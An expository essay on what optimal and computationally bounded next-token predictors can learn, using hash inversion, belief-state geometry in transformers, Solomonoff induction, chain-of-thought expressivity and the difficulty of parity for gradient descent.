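People also make mistakes, and Yudkowsky points out that training rewards a model for predicting a mistake rather than for being prone to it. Suppose 5 percent of pupils subtract the smaller digit from the larger in every column, so that they write 52 − 17 = 45 instead of 35, and other pupils give this wrong answer only once in 500 times. After seeing it, the optimal predictor assigns 96 percent probability to the faulty method. If the next problem is 71 − 46, it assigns about 96 percent to the wrong answer, 35, and loses 0.05 bits when the pupil writes it. A predictor that treated the first answer as a slip, and still gave this kind of error one chance in 500, would lose about 9 bits.

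The good predictor also needs the correct answer to 71 − 46, which is 25, because most pupils will write it. Yudkowsky compares such a predictor to an actress who plays a person well enough to make the same errors without being as error-prone herself.

His most extreme case is "mongo", a made-up word that an imagined mind predicts with 20 percent probability, for a loss of 2.3 bits. About 230,000 strings of letters share its pattern of consonant, vowel, consonant, consonant, vowel. A predictor given only this pattern would lose 17.8 bits, so the speaker's earlier words and social media history would have to supply about 15.5 bits of evidence for this word. They might if the speaker had used it in an old joke. But the predictor's probability is an average over the speaker's possible states, so at least one of those states has to make "mongo" at least 20 percent likely. If the choice depended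 on noise in the brain that left no trace, no amount of inference would reach that figure.

The critic who compared such feats to foreseeing lottery numbers, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit, was referring only to random errors. He notes that the simplest way to predict a systematic error is often to emulate the process that produces it, as with the faulty subtraction. A lottery draw of six numbers from 49 has about 14 million possible outcomes, and the optimal predictor has a loss of 23.7 bits on it, the same as a person who knows only the rules. The comparison therefore applies only to whatever part of "mongo" was random, not to any part that came from habits evident in the speaker's history. Neither Yudkowsky nor Kulveit has evidence about how large each part is.

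The two factors in the formula also correspond to two abilities. P(next | z, past) requires continuing a text as a given person would, and P(z | past) requires working out which person, in which state of mind, is writing. Yudkowsky guesses that for "mongo" the second is much harder. He therefore objects to picturing GPT as a simulator of people plus a weaker process that chooses whom to simulate.

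### Two experiments with missing information

In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Marc Finzi and colleagues tested whether networks learn to infer causes even when the program that produces the data never does so. Their first source of data was a cellular automaton, a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that change in steps. They used Rule 30, which sets a cell's new value based on its old value and those of its two neighbours. The program picks a random row of 32 cells, applies the rule four times, and deletes the first h cells of the starting row. The model is given the rest of the starting row and has to predict the final row.

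The h missing bits are the latent variable. Each final cell depends on nine starting cells, so when h is five, up to 13 final cells are uncertain and the model can compute the rest. A predictor that treated the uncertain cells as coin flips would lose up to 13 bits, while the optimal predictor loses only five. As with the eight-letter hashes, it can run all 32 possible starting rows forward and rule out those that stop matching the text.

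Finzi and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, with h from zero to five. The loss fell to h bits, the theoretical minimum, in every case. The computation needed to reach it grew exponentially with h, as expected if the model tries all 2ʰ candidates, though the experiment does not show this directly. Six settings are limited evidence of exponential growth, and five missing bits are far fewer than the 256 of a hash. Still, the experiment adds to the theorems about hashes a case small enough for a real network to learn the backward step, with computation rising as the theory suggests.

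In the second experiment, the inference takes little computation. The source is a Markov chain with eight symbols, in which the probability of each symbol depends only on the one before. An 8 × 8 table lists these probabilities, with one row for each preceding symbol. The program draws a random table, uses it to generate 512 symbols, and then gives the model the table with h rows missing, followed by the symbols. The model only has to look up the probabilities in the rows it is given, but it has to estimate those in a missing row from what has followed that row's symbol so far.

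A missing row has infinitely many possible values, but the sum over them can reduce to a simple count. If every possible row is equally likely beforehand, a symbol that has come next in k of n cases gets probability (k + 1)/(n + 8). For 6 of 12 cases, that is 7/20, or 35 percent. The models learned to look up the visible rows early in training and to estimate the missing ones later. Whenever some rows were visible and others missing, their final loss matched that of a predictor that does both. The program that generated the data does no such counting because it had the whole table.

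The computation needed to infer a cause depends on whether there is a shortcut, not on how many causes are possible. Without limits on computation, a short program can always undo another by trying every input. With a limit, the predictor may need a special method for each kind of source, and that method can be longer than the program that generated the data. Finzi and colleagues think there is probably no fixed bound on this difference in length, but they have not proved it. They also argue that the effect isn't specific to reading from left to right. Any model that assigns a probability to a finished text, rather than just producing new ones, must account for all the causes that could have produced it.

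### Posteriors inside trained networks

A low loss does not reveal how a network arrives at its predictions. To look inside, researchers use hidden Markov models, which move at random between hidden states and emit a token with each move. An observer who knows the model can calculate the exact posterior over its states, called the belief state, after every token. If the row vector η holds the current probabilities of the states, and the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ holds the probability of moving from each state to each other state while emitting token x, the belief state after seeing x is

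η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾𝟏)

where 𝟏 is a column of ones, so that the denominator is the probability of x and makes the new probabilities sum to one. This is Bayes' rule together with the move to the next state.

Shai and colleagues trained transformers on tokens from such sources. One source had three hidden states, so each belief state is a point in a triangle, and the reachable points form a fractal. They fitted a linear formula from the network's 64 internal activations to the belief states and recovered the fractal. When they randomly reassigned the belief states to inputs and repeated the fit, every point fell near the centre of the triangle, so the pattern was not an artefact of the fitting.

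Another of their sources emits two random bits and then a third that indicates whether the two differ. It has five hidden states, but an observer can be in any of 36 belief states, many of which give the same probabilities for the next token. The network's activations still differed between these states. Distances between activations correlated strongly with distances between belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) but only weakly with distances between next-token probabilities (0.31). As in the cycle of 0, 1 and a random digit, information that does not affect the next token can help predict later ones.

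These networks were tiny, and Shai and colleagues did not test whether the networks used the belief states to make predictions. Optimal prediction also does not require a linear representation of the belief state, since somebody has built a transformer by hand that solves the two-bit task perfectly without one.

Later work studies larger and more realistic cases. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) reports a transformer with 2.68 million parameters whose uncertainty tracked the exact Bayesian calculation, and stayed close to it on sequences two and a half times as long as those it had trained on. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) addresses cases where hidden facts have too many combinations for a network to represent each one. Ten independent facts with three possible values each have 59,049 combinations, but two numbers per fact, 20 in all, are enough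 to specify their separate posteriors. This representation is exact only if the facts remain independent given the text, and the suspects' secrets in a detective novel usually do not.

Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six ordinary open language models sequences of 20,000 letters generated by 40 hidden Markov models. Most of these processes were newly designed, so they are unlikely to have appeared in the training data. A linear readout recovered the belief states with peak R² values between 0.83 and 0.99. When the researchers replaced the belief state in the activations with a different one, the predictions shifted to match the new belief, while writing in a random belief did not produce the same shift. This is better evidence that the language models use the posterior, though part of the effect could come from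 the next-token probabilities, which the belief state contains. The predictions were still well short of optimal. The main model typically predicted about as well as an ideal observer who sees only the last three to five letters.

Evidence about natural language is more limited, because nobody knows the true posterior over the causes of a real text. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, avoided this problem by adding a known cause. A language model wrote ordinary-looking text while a hidden variable with eight states biased its choice of words. The variable usually kept its state from one token to the next, and otherwise moved to a neighbouring state on a ring. An ideal observer who knew the full set-up could identify the current state 76 percent of the time. A linear readout of the activations of a small transformer trained only on the text identified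 it 58 percent of the time, against 12.5 percent for guessing. The readout's fit to the full posterior was moderate (R² = 0.49). A network trained on text whose hidden variable could jump to any other state reached 0.41 on the same documents, so most of the fit came from detecting the bias in word choice and little from modelling how the variable moves.

*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes it as an open question whether language models hold posteriors in this form over causes that nobody deliberately built into the data, such as the purpose of a passage. A search through the activations of pretrained models found one candidate that was supported by both prediction and intervention.

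### When the generating program is unknown

A predictor of real text doesn't know the rules by which hidden facts turn into words, and has to infer those as well. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff took this to its limit by treating the whole generating program as the latent variable. Fix a programming language in which programs are strings of bits. As *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) sets it out, a text x receives the weight

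M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p))

where the sum runs over all programs p whose output begins with x, and ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. The probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x1)/M(x), the weight of the programs that continue with a 1 divided by the weight of all programs that fit so far. A program that is ten bits shorter than another starts with 1,024 times its weight, and a program drops out as soon as its output contradicts the text.

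Solomonoff's predictor learns fast. If a program of 1,000 bits writes the text, that program alone contributes 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ to the sum at every point, so the predictor's total loss is at most 1,000 bits, even if the text is a trillion bits long. Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff induction* (2026) gives the corresponding result for averages over random sources, which is that the predictor's total loss exceeds that of any source in the average by at most −log₂ of that source's initial weight.

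No computer can run this predictor. Adding up the weights requires determining which programs will eventually reproduce the text, but some programs run forever without printing another bit, and no general method can identify them. We can compute better and better approximations to M(x) from below, but we can never know how close they are.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that a better algorithm would not help, in an argument that Sterkenburg restates. For any predictor that a computer can run, a short program can build a sequence by running the predictor at each step and adding the bit with the lower predicted probability, or either bit if the probabilities are equal. The predictor gives every bit of this sequence a probability of at most one half, so its loss is at least 1 bit for each bit in the sequence. A predictor that used the short program would have no loss. The argument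 also proves that Solomonoff's predictor is uncomputable. Its total loss on any sequence that a program can generate has a fixed upper limit, but if a computer could run it, its loss on the sequence built this way would grow without limit.

The same trick works on a real language model. Anyone with a copy can run it and, at each step, write down the token it gives the lowest probability. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the model's loss is at least 15.6 bits on every token of the resulting text, which is no better than guessing at random.

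Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, asked whether some computable predictor could at least handle all simple sequences, meaning those that a program of at most n bits can generate. A predictor succeeds on a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Some predictors succeed on all of these sequences, but each must be about n bits long or longer. The proof uses a sequence in which every bit is the opposite of the predictor's prediction. A program can generate this sequence by running the predictor and flipping each prediction, so the program is barely longer than the predictor. If the predictor were much shorter than n bits, this sequence would be among those it must learn, but it would get every bit wrong. A powerful predictor therefore cannot be simple, even with unlimited time and data. Legg also proved that for any consistent system of axioms there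 is a limit, probably at an n of around 1,000, beyond which the system cannot prove that any particular predictor succeeds.

Unlike the results about hashes, these results need no unproven assumption, but they concern a different obstacle. Extra time is enough to crack a hash, but it doesn't help a predictor with the sequence constructed to defeat it, because the predictor lacks information. A slightly longer program that contains a copy of the predictor gets the whole sequence right. Each predictor also fails on its own sequence, whereas the same list of hashes defeats every fast predictor if the hash function is secure, and people publish hashes without any predictor in mind.

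Legg's paper also shows that a simple predictor can learn human text. One short program learns to predict every sequence whose first n bits some program generates in fewer than 2ⁿ steps, for every n beyond some point. By the 300th bit, that limit exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe. After seeing n bits, the short program runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps and predicts the next bit from the first one whose output matches those n bits. Only sequences that take an astronomical time to generate can therefore require a complex predictor. Legg's short program would learn to predict the endless list of hashes if the script chose its plaintexts by a fixed pseudorandom rule, and it would also learn to predict the text written against a language model.

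For anything that people and their computers can write, then, the obstacle is computing time rather than computability. In *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026) argue that a theory of efficient learning has to start from descriptions that a computer can unpack within a time limit, rather than the descriptions with no time limit that Solomonoff's predictor uses. They note that, under standard cryptographic conjectures, no efficient method can learn from every source that can be sampled efficiently, though narrower classes of sources may well be efficiently learnable.

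## The best prediction a limited computer can make

A predictor that cannot relate a hash to its plaintext can do no better than treat the hash as random. Its best prediction therefore gives each of the 16 hexadecimal characters a probability of 1/16 at every position in the hash. For the plaintext that follows, its best prediction is the usual distribution of plaintexts. If the plaintexts are random letters, each letter gets a probability of 1/26. If they are English words, common words get a higher probability than rare ones.

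These probabilities are calibrated, since a character that gets a probability of 1/16 comes next one time in 16. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Adam Kalai and colleagues, explains why minimising log loss tends to produce calibration even in weak models. If the probabilities that a model puts above some threshold are too high overall, multiplying them all by the same factor below one, and then rescaling everything to sum to one, would lower the loss. A model that could make this simple adjustment but hasn't is therefore not at its minimum loss. But a calibrated model that cannot work out a plaintext will print wrong ones when it generates text. Kalai and colleagues make the same point about requests to decrypt a message. Answering "I don't know" would avoid the error, but lists of hashes don't contain that phrase, so giving it any probability would raise the loss.

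### How far a partial search gets

Most limits on computation allow some searching. There are 2^37.6 possible plaintexts of eight random letters. Suppose a predictor can hash 2^30 candidates, about a billion, and does so as soon as it has read the hash. It finds the plaintext about 0.5 percent of the time and then saves all 37.6 bits. Otherwise it saves only 0.007 bits, by ruling out the candidates it has tried. On average it saves 0.2 bits.

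The predictor does much better if it waits until it has seen the first two letters. Only 26⁶ plaintexts then remain, about 309 million, and it can test them all. It loses 9.4 bits on the first two letters and nothing on the other six. With 20 random letters, it would lose 66 bits on the first 14 and nothing on the last six. The best bounded predictor therefore stops relying on letter frequencies a few characters before the plaintext ends, when the remainder is short enough to search.

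Commenters on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* disagreed about whether small successes matter. One argued that raising the probability of a correct hash from 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁰ still helps. That would reduce log loss by 33 bits per pair. But a predictor can only gain those bits if it has some information about every pair, and a search that covers one candidate in 200 gives almost no information when it fails. Some one-way functions leak such information. A function that copies half of its input unchanged and scrambles the other half is still hard to invert, but the best bounded predictor would read off the copied half. The designers of SHA-256 tried to avoid any such leak.

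Well-known plaintexts are an easy exception. The SHA-256 hash of "password" begins with 5e884898 and appears on many web pages, so a model can memorise it like any other phrase. A predictor can also test a short list of likely plaintexts. If 30 percent of the entries in a leaked list come evenly from a million common passwords, a predictor that compares each new hash, starting at its first character, with the hashes of those passwords saves an average of 77 bits per entry, about 70 on the hash and 7 on the password. The other 70 percent of entries look as random as before.

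### Entropy under a time limit

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* gives a definition of randomness that depends on the observer's computing time. Take a random text X and a time limit T, and consider every program P that can, within the limit, both compute the probability of any given text and produce random samples. Let P* be the program that minimises

|P| + average of log₂(1/P(X))

where |P| is the program's length in bits. The average log loss of P* is the *time-bounded entropy* of X. Finzi and colleagues call the length of P* the *epiplexity* of X, meaning the structure that an observer with this time limit can learn from it. Because the length counts, a table of common passwords belongs in P* only if the passwords recur often enough to save more bits than the table takes up. The bounded optimum pays nothing for its size, so its loss can be somewhat lower than the time-bounded entropy.

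The hash of eight random letters has 37.6 bits of ordinary entropy. Its time-bounded entropy is about the same for an observer who has time to hash all 209 billion candidates, but close to 256 bits for one who can hash only a few.

Finzi and colleagues prove that pseudorandom generators have almost maximal time-bounded entropy. If a generator stretches a short seed into n bits, every polynomial-time predictor has an average loss of at least n − 2 − nε bits, where ε is the largest advantage any efficient test has in telling the output from random bits. The proof uses the predictor's loss as a test, as Mazor and colleagues did, but with many thresholds at once. On truly random strings, a predictor can save 1 bit or more (that is, have a loss of at most n − 1) on at most half of them, 2 bits or more on at most a quarter, and so on. On the generator's output, each of these shares can be larger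 by at most ε, because otherwise the predictor's loss would give an efficient test with an advantage above ε. Adding up the shares, and allowing one more bit for fractions of a bit, gives an average saving of at most 2 + nε bits.

For a generator that stretches 128 bits into a million, with an ε of 2⁻⁴⁰, this guarantees a loss of more than 999,997 bits. The epiplexity is at most a constant plus nε, so P* is little more than a program that gives every bit a probability of one half. Finzi and colleagues also classify hashes and API keys (randomly generated passwords for software) as having a lot of randomness and almost nothing to learn.

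The earlier paper *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, gives similar advice based on a betting market in mathematical statements. A share in a statement pays a dollar if the statement is true, and the share's price serves as the statement's probability. The market is a *logical inductor* if no trader who chooses trades in polynomial time can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount.

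Suppose that each day brings a new statement that a certain digit of π is a 7, and the digits are too far out for anyone to compute in time. If the price stayed at 12 cents, a trader could sell a share every day, later pay out a dollar on about a tenth of them, and make an average profit of 2 cents. If the price stayed at 8 cents, the trader would buy. The price therefore has to approach 10 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues prove this for any sequence of statements that is easy to list and pseudorandom with frequency p, meaning that the fraction of true statements is p both in the whole sequence and in every infinite selection an efficient rule could make from it, even a rule that uses the market's prices. Each digit's price later moves to zero or one dollar, once there has been time to compute the digit.

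The theorem shows, however, only that a market must eventually quote the long-run frequency if efficient traders cannot exploit it. The market may need far more time than any of the traders, and the theorem does not limit how long the price takes to settle, so it does not show that an efficient predictor could learn all such frequencies. Once somebody knows a frequency, such as 1/16 for each possible character of a hash, quoting it takes almost no computation.

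### Why the lowest loss passes small tests

Cao and Vempala prove a theorem about recurrent neural networks that seems to conflict with all this. These networks process text one token at a time and pass a working memory from each step to the next. A distinguisher takes the text so far and the next k tokens as input, and outputs 0 or 1. Its advantage is the difference between how often it outputs 1 on the model's continuations and on the real ones, averaged over all positions in real documents.

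Cao and Vempala consider distinguishers with a window k, a maximum size ℓ and a limit on running time. They show that minimising the next-token loss at just two network sizes gives, with a probability of at least 90 percent, a model that none of these distinguishers can tell from the data with an advantage above a chosen tolerance ε. The model's size grows in proportion to k²(ℓ + k)/ε⁴ and does not depend on document length.

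The proof starts with a way to correct a model that fails a test. Suppose a model makes an arithmetic error in half of the k-token passages it writes, the data contain no such errors, and a small network can detect them. This network is a distinguisher with advantage α = 0.5. The correction multiplies the probability of every passage that contains an error by e^(−α), which is 0.61 here, and then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. Each correct passage becomes 1.24 times as likely, so the loss on real text falls by 0.32 bits per passage. In general, a distinguisher with advantage α can be used to lower the average loss by at least α²/(4k) per token, measured with natural logarithms.

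The corrected model is itself a network, slightly larger than the original because it contains the distinguisher. If some distinguisher had an advantage above ε, the best network of the larger size would beat the best of the smaller size by more than ε²/4k. So if the larger network improves the loss by less than that, no distinguisher has an advantage above ε against the smaller one, and we don't need to search for one to know this. The loss can fall by this much only a limited number of times before it reaches the entropy, so if we choose the smaller size at random from a long enough range, moving to the larger size usually won't produce such a drop.

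A small program can check whether a hash matches the letters that follow it by hashing the letters and comparing the result. A model at the bounded optimum generates 64 random characters followed by unrelated letters, and almost certainly no string of eight letters has that hash. The program can therefore distinguish the model's output from the data nearly every time, even though the model has the lowest loss possible within its limit.

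The conflict disappears once the limit includes running time. To give the next token's probability, a corrected network has to run the distinguisher on every possible passage of k tokens and add up the results. For a hash and eight letters, k is 72, and with 36 possible characters there are about 2³⁷² passages. The network stays small because it reuses the same few nodes for each passage in turn. Cao and Vempala's theorem is about networks that are allowed to run this long. If the limit rules out slow networks, it rules out the corrected one, and the best remaining model can fail the test.

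The running time can be enormous even for short windows. With two symbols, k = 10 and ε = 0.1, the proof allows up to about 2,800 corrections, each of which can multiply the running time by about 10,000. Cao and Vempala point out that shortcuts can replace the full search when the data have a suitable structure, so real text may need much less time. But they expect exponential time to be unavoidable for some sources, such as numbers followed by their prime factors.

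A model can also fail on hashes and still satisfy the theorem, because the advantage is averaged over all positions. If hashed pairs make up a millionth of the text, a checker that catches every false pair has an advantage of about a millionth, well within a tolerance of 0.01. Lowering the tolerance to a millionth would multiply the size bound by 10¹⁶.

Log loss does not directly reward a model for generating genuine pairs of a hash and its phrase. A commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* imagined a model that picks some phrases, computes their hashes, and prints one of the hashes followed by its phrase. Suppose a predictor puts half of its probability on 1,000 such pairs and the other half on random characters. Half of the pairs it generates are then genuine. But real lists almost never contain its 1,000 phrases, so its loss on nearly every real pair is 1 bit higher than that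 of a predictor without the trick. The best bounded predictor therefore doesn't use the trick, even though this means it doesn't generate the genuine pairs.

### Parameters, data and serial steps

Running time is one of several limits on a predictor, and each causes a different kind of loss. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* illustrates a limit on the model's form with the trigram models of the 1980s, which predicted each word from the two before it. In "She lost it and was completely out of her mind", such a model has only "out of" to predict "her" from. If "he" and "she" are equally common, and the next word is always "his" or "her" to match, the model loses at least 1 bit on that word on average. More data or computing time would not reduce this loss. The model would need parameters for longer contexts, and their number grows exponentially with context length if it stores every combination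 separately.

A limit on data matters most for arbitrary facts such as birthdays. If a person's birthday isn't in the training text, no amount of computation will reveal it. To estimate how often this happens, Kalai and colleagues use Alan Turing's idea that the share of examples occurring exactly once in a sample is roughly the probability that the next example will be new. Suppose a model trains on a billion statements of birthdays, and 20 percent of them concern people whose birthday is given only once. A calibrated model that gives a date whenever the data would give one must then get at least about 19 percent of birthdays wrong. To predict hashes, by contrast, a model needs more computation rather than more examples.

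Yudkowsky points to another limit, the number of steps a model can take in a row, which he puts at about 200 per token for GPT-4. He notes that a person can take an hour to write a rap battle, but the loss rewards a model for predicting it on the fly. Kulveit replies that people can also improvise, and that what the loss rewards is weak evidence of what the system will do.

In a transformer, the computation at each token passes once through a fixed stack of layers. A layer can use what lower layers have computed at earlier tokens, but not what higher layers have. So in a network with 100 layers, no chain of steps can be longer than 100 layers. A longer text allows more computation in parallel, but it doesn't lengthen this chain. The text contains some results of the writer's work, since the first line of a couplet narrows down the rhyme in the second, but it leaves out the drafts the writer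 threw away.

Theorists study this limit by letting the text grow while the number of layers stays constant, an idealisation that *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes in detail. Under common assumptions about numerical precision, such a transformer can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, as *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) explains. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve with gates that compute AND, OR, NOT and majority votes. Most theorists believe that some easy-looking tasks lie outside it, such as following five cups through a long series of shuffles and giving their final order. As with hashes, nobody has proved this. It depends on the conjecture that TC⁰ differs from a class called NC¹, whose circuits can get slowly deeper as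 the input gets longer.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* gives a possible example of such a limit. Finzi and colleagues trained transformers to predict the state of a row of 64 cells after 48 steps of Rule 30, given the starting row. The starting row completely determines the result, and an ordinary program can compute it with only 3,072 cell updates. The transformers made no progress, so they predicted the result no better than if it were random. In another experiment with only eight steps, a transformer predicted the result perfectly. The failure at 48 steps is consistent with the transformers having too few serial computation steps, but the experiment can't rule out that a solution exists and training missed it.

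SHA-256 has 64 rounds, each of which needs the result of the one before. A network with 100 layers would have fewer than two layers per round, so unless it uses a shortcut that nobody knows, it probably cannot compute even one hash in a single pass. Such a network could not search for the last six letters of a plaintext, or even check whether the last letter is right, so it would have to predict every letter, including the last, from letter frequencies.

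### What written-out reasoning changes

A model can get around this limit by writing down intermediate results, a practice known as chain of thought. Each token it writes becomes input to the bottom layer when it computes the next token, so the number of steps it can do in sequence grows with every token. A network with 100 layers that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning can carry out up to a million layers of computation in a row.

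Malach (2023), in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*, gave an early theoretical account of how much writing out intermediate steps adds. He studied linear predictors, which score each possible next token by a weighted sum over the text so far and choose the highest-scoring one. A linear predictor can't compute in one step whether two bits differ, but it can first write whether at least one of them is 1, then whether both are, and subtract the second result from the first. Malach proved that linear predictors can learn to approximate any function that a computer can compute efficiently, if their training data spell out the intermediate steps. He also trained a simple 775-million-parameter network to multiply four-digit numbers in this way, without the attention mechanism that lets transformers look back at earlier tokens.

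The condition about training data matters for Yudkowsky's argument because published text usually contains the result of the writer's work without the steps, so a model trained to predict it must often predict the result directly. Spelling out the steps would turn one hard prediction into many easy ones. This doesn't help with hashes, because if the function is secure, there is no short series of steps from the hash back to the plaintext.

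An experiment from 2021, described in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026), showed the same effect. A model with six billion parameters solved 20.6 percent of a set of school mathematics problems when it wrote out its working, and 5.2 percent when researchers trained it to give only the answer. In a more recent example from Kalai and colleagues, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 reliably counts the letters in a word by spelling it out first. They take this as a sign that it is a better model for this task than DeepSeek-V3, which answers directly.

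How much reasoning a problem needs depends on its length. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) shows that a transformer given a fixed number of extra tokens stays within TC⁰, because a shallow circuit could try every possible sequence of those tokens in parallel. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026) reviews a result that a transformer with T tokens can imitate any circuit of T gates. If the number of tokens can grow as any polynomial in the problem's length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time.

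Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, prove that further reasoning never stops adding power. For inputs of length n, transformers that write about n^1.01 tokens can solve some problems that transformers limited to about n tokens cannot. The proof needs no unproven assumptions. It combines a classical theorem that computers can solve more problems when they have more time with the fact that written reasoning and ordinary computation can simulate each other with moderate overhead. A reasoning transformer can carry out t steps of a conventional program in about t tokens, and a conventional program can reproduce t tokens of reasoning in roughly t² steps.

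A model can also add steps without writing them out. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) discusses looped transformers, which send their internal results through the same layers again without turning them into words. One pass per token is therefore a limit of a particular design, not of next-token prediction itself.

Reasoning moves the bounded optimum towards what an ordinary computer could achieve in the same time, but not beyond it, so the impossibility results about pseudorandom text still apply. Testing candidates in written reasoning is also slow. Even at one token per candidate and 100 tokens per second, a model would take 66 years to test every eight-letter plaintext. The model could instead write a short program that does the same search in seconds on fast hardware.

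## What training by gradient descent rewards

Training starts from random weights and changes them a little at a time, so whether it gets near the bounded optimum depends on which small changes reduce the prediction loss.

In the comments on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Jan Kulveit grants Yudkowsky that some predictions take superhuman powers, but replies that this "does not inform us about what GPT-x will learn". Similarly, people would profit from predicting winning lottery numbers, but we can infer little from that about what they can do. Kulveit argues that people and GPTs both face a problem of "cognitive economy", which is how to divide limited computation to minimize total prediction error. Even a very smart bounded mind would probably spend little effort on a string introduced as a list of random numbers, especially if working out how they were generated took a lot of computation.

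The AI researcher Paul Christiano made a similar point in the same discussion with a variant of rock-paper-scissors. The player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted with RSA, a widely used system that anyone who could factor large numbers could break. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, so in one sense the game is much harder than proving Fermat's Last Theorem. But if training produces a player that wins 33 percent of the time, it has produced nothing better than random play, and the difficulty of perfect play is beside the point. (The encryption has to mix in random padding, as real systems do. Otherwise the player could encrypt all three moves with the public key and see which one matches.)

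Kulveit and Christiano object only to the comparison of difficulty, and both accept Yudkowsky's conclusion that training on human text does not limit a model to human ability.

Yudkowsky's defenders answer that his argument concerns which changes would still lower the loss, not the minimum loss. Training still favours improvement in a network that predicts text as well as a person would, provided a better predictor would have a lower loss. One commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* notes that developers modify a GPT when it fails at predictions no human could make, whereas nobody operates on a person's brain after each wrong guess.

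Nothing special happens to the loss at human level, which is a good answer to the claim that imitation must stop there. But a lower loss has to be reachable through a series of small changes that each help. In the encrypted game, a player who predicts the opponent's move at random has a loss of 1.58 bits per move. That loss could in principle be zero, yet training never reduces it.

### Small changes and partial credit

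Write θ for the network's weights and L(θ) for its average loss. The gradient ∇L lists how fast the loss changes with each weight, and one step of gradient descent is

θ_new = θ − η∇L(θ)

where η is a small positive number. The step lowers the loss by about η times the squared length of the gradient. If the gradient is close to zero, the weights barely move, however much lower the loss may be elsewhere.

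A network gives every token a score and turns the scores into probabilities. If the next character of a hash is 7, and the network gave each of the 16 possible characters a probability of 1/16, training with log loss pushes the score of 7 up with strength 15/16 and the other 15 scores down with strength 1/16 each. Other hashes have different characters in that place, so these pushes cancel out over many hashes. They add up only if the next character correlates with something the network computes from the earlier text, or would compute after a small change.

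Grammar offers many such correlations. A network that has learned only to check whether the previous word ends in "s" can predict "are" better than before, because "the dogs are" is more common than "the bus are". It can then learn finer distinctions that correct the remaining errors. Partial skill at arithmetic also helps. The last digit of a sum depends only on the last digits of the numbers added, so a network that can work out only this digit reduces its loss by 3.3 bits per sum.

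Hash inversion gives gradient descent almost no signal that a guess is getting closer. A candidate plaintext with seven of its eight letters right has a hash that matches the true one in about one character out of 16, the same as a completely wrong candidate.

A rare success does not help much either. Suppose a network guesses the next hexadecimal character, cannot check the guess, and is right with probability ε. Moving a small share w of its probability from the base rates to the guess changes the loss, measured with natural logarithms, by about (1 − 16ε)w, so the loss falls only if the guess is right more than one time in 16. A guess that is right 7 percent of the time, instead of the 6.25 percent expected by chance, saves at most 0.0007 bits per character. The commenter who imagined a model that picks phrases and then hashes them argued on similar grounds that training would select against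 a strategy that succeeds so rarely.

An early experiment fits this picture. *Using fuzzy bits and neural networks to partially invert few rounds* (2019) describes networks trained to invert shortened versions of several hash functions, including SHA-1, which normally has 80 rounds. A network could sometimes invert one round. With two rounds it got at least 10 bits wrong, and with more rounds it got most bits wrong. These networks were small, so the exact point of failure means little for current ones.

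Training can therefore make gradual progress on examples like Yudkowsky's detective novel, but not on examples like his hashes. In the novel, a network lowers its loss on the murderer's name as soon as it learns what a muddy footprint means, before it has learned anything about alibis. Hashes make the clearest case that perfect prediction is beyond human ability, but they are a poor guide to what a network will learn in training.

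### Parity, where almost right is worth nothing

Parity problems can separate the limits of gradient descent from the limits of computation. Secure hashes can't, because they are hard for every efficient method. Suppose every line of a text has 50 random bits followed by one more bit, which is 1 if the number of ones at certain secret positions is odd. The positions are the same on every line, and anyone who knows them can predict the last bit with certainty.

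The secret positions are easy to find with algebra. Each line gives an equation in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, with 50 unknowns, one for whether each position belongs to the secret set. Shoshani and Shamir (2025) point out in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* that Gaussian elimination solves such equations from a number of examples proportional to the number of bits. For 50 bits, that means somewhat more than 50 lines and on the order of 50³ = 125,000 steps.

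Gradient descent has much more trouble, because a nearly correct set of positions predicts no better than chance. If a network has found all but one of the secret positions, the bit it misses is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its prediction is right exactly half of the time. The same is true of every other wrong set of positions.

*Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017) proves that the gradient for such problems is essentially the same whichever set is the right one, and that a deeper or wider network does not help. This is because anything the network computes from the 50 bits correlates only weakly with most of the possible answers. If each bit is written as +1 or −1, and the computed quantity is scaled so that its average square is 1, its squared correlations with all 2⁵⁰ possible parities add up to exactly 1. Its typical correlation with any one parity is therefore at most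 about 2⁻²⁵, or three in a hundred million. Random fluctuations in a sample of n lines are about 1/√n, so this signal stands out only after about 2⁵⁰ lines, or roughly a thousand trillion.

That argument applies to a secret set chosen at random, so it leaves open whether gradient descent could learn one particular parity, such as the parity of all the bits, which networks also fail to learn in practice. Shoshani and Shamir prove a limit that holds for every fixed parity, for networks with one hidden layer, random initial weights, and some random noise added at each step of gradient descent. If the parity involves k bits, then with high probability the network's performance stays within e^(−k/18) of what it would get by always answering zero, unless the number of steps or the size of the network is exponential in k. The limit comes from training, since a network with only k + 1 hidden units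 can compute the parity exactly.

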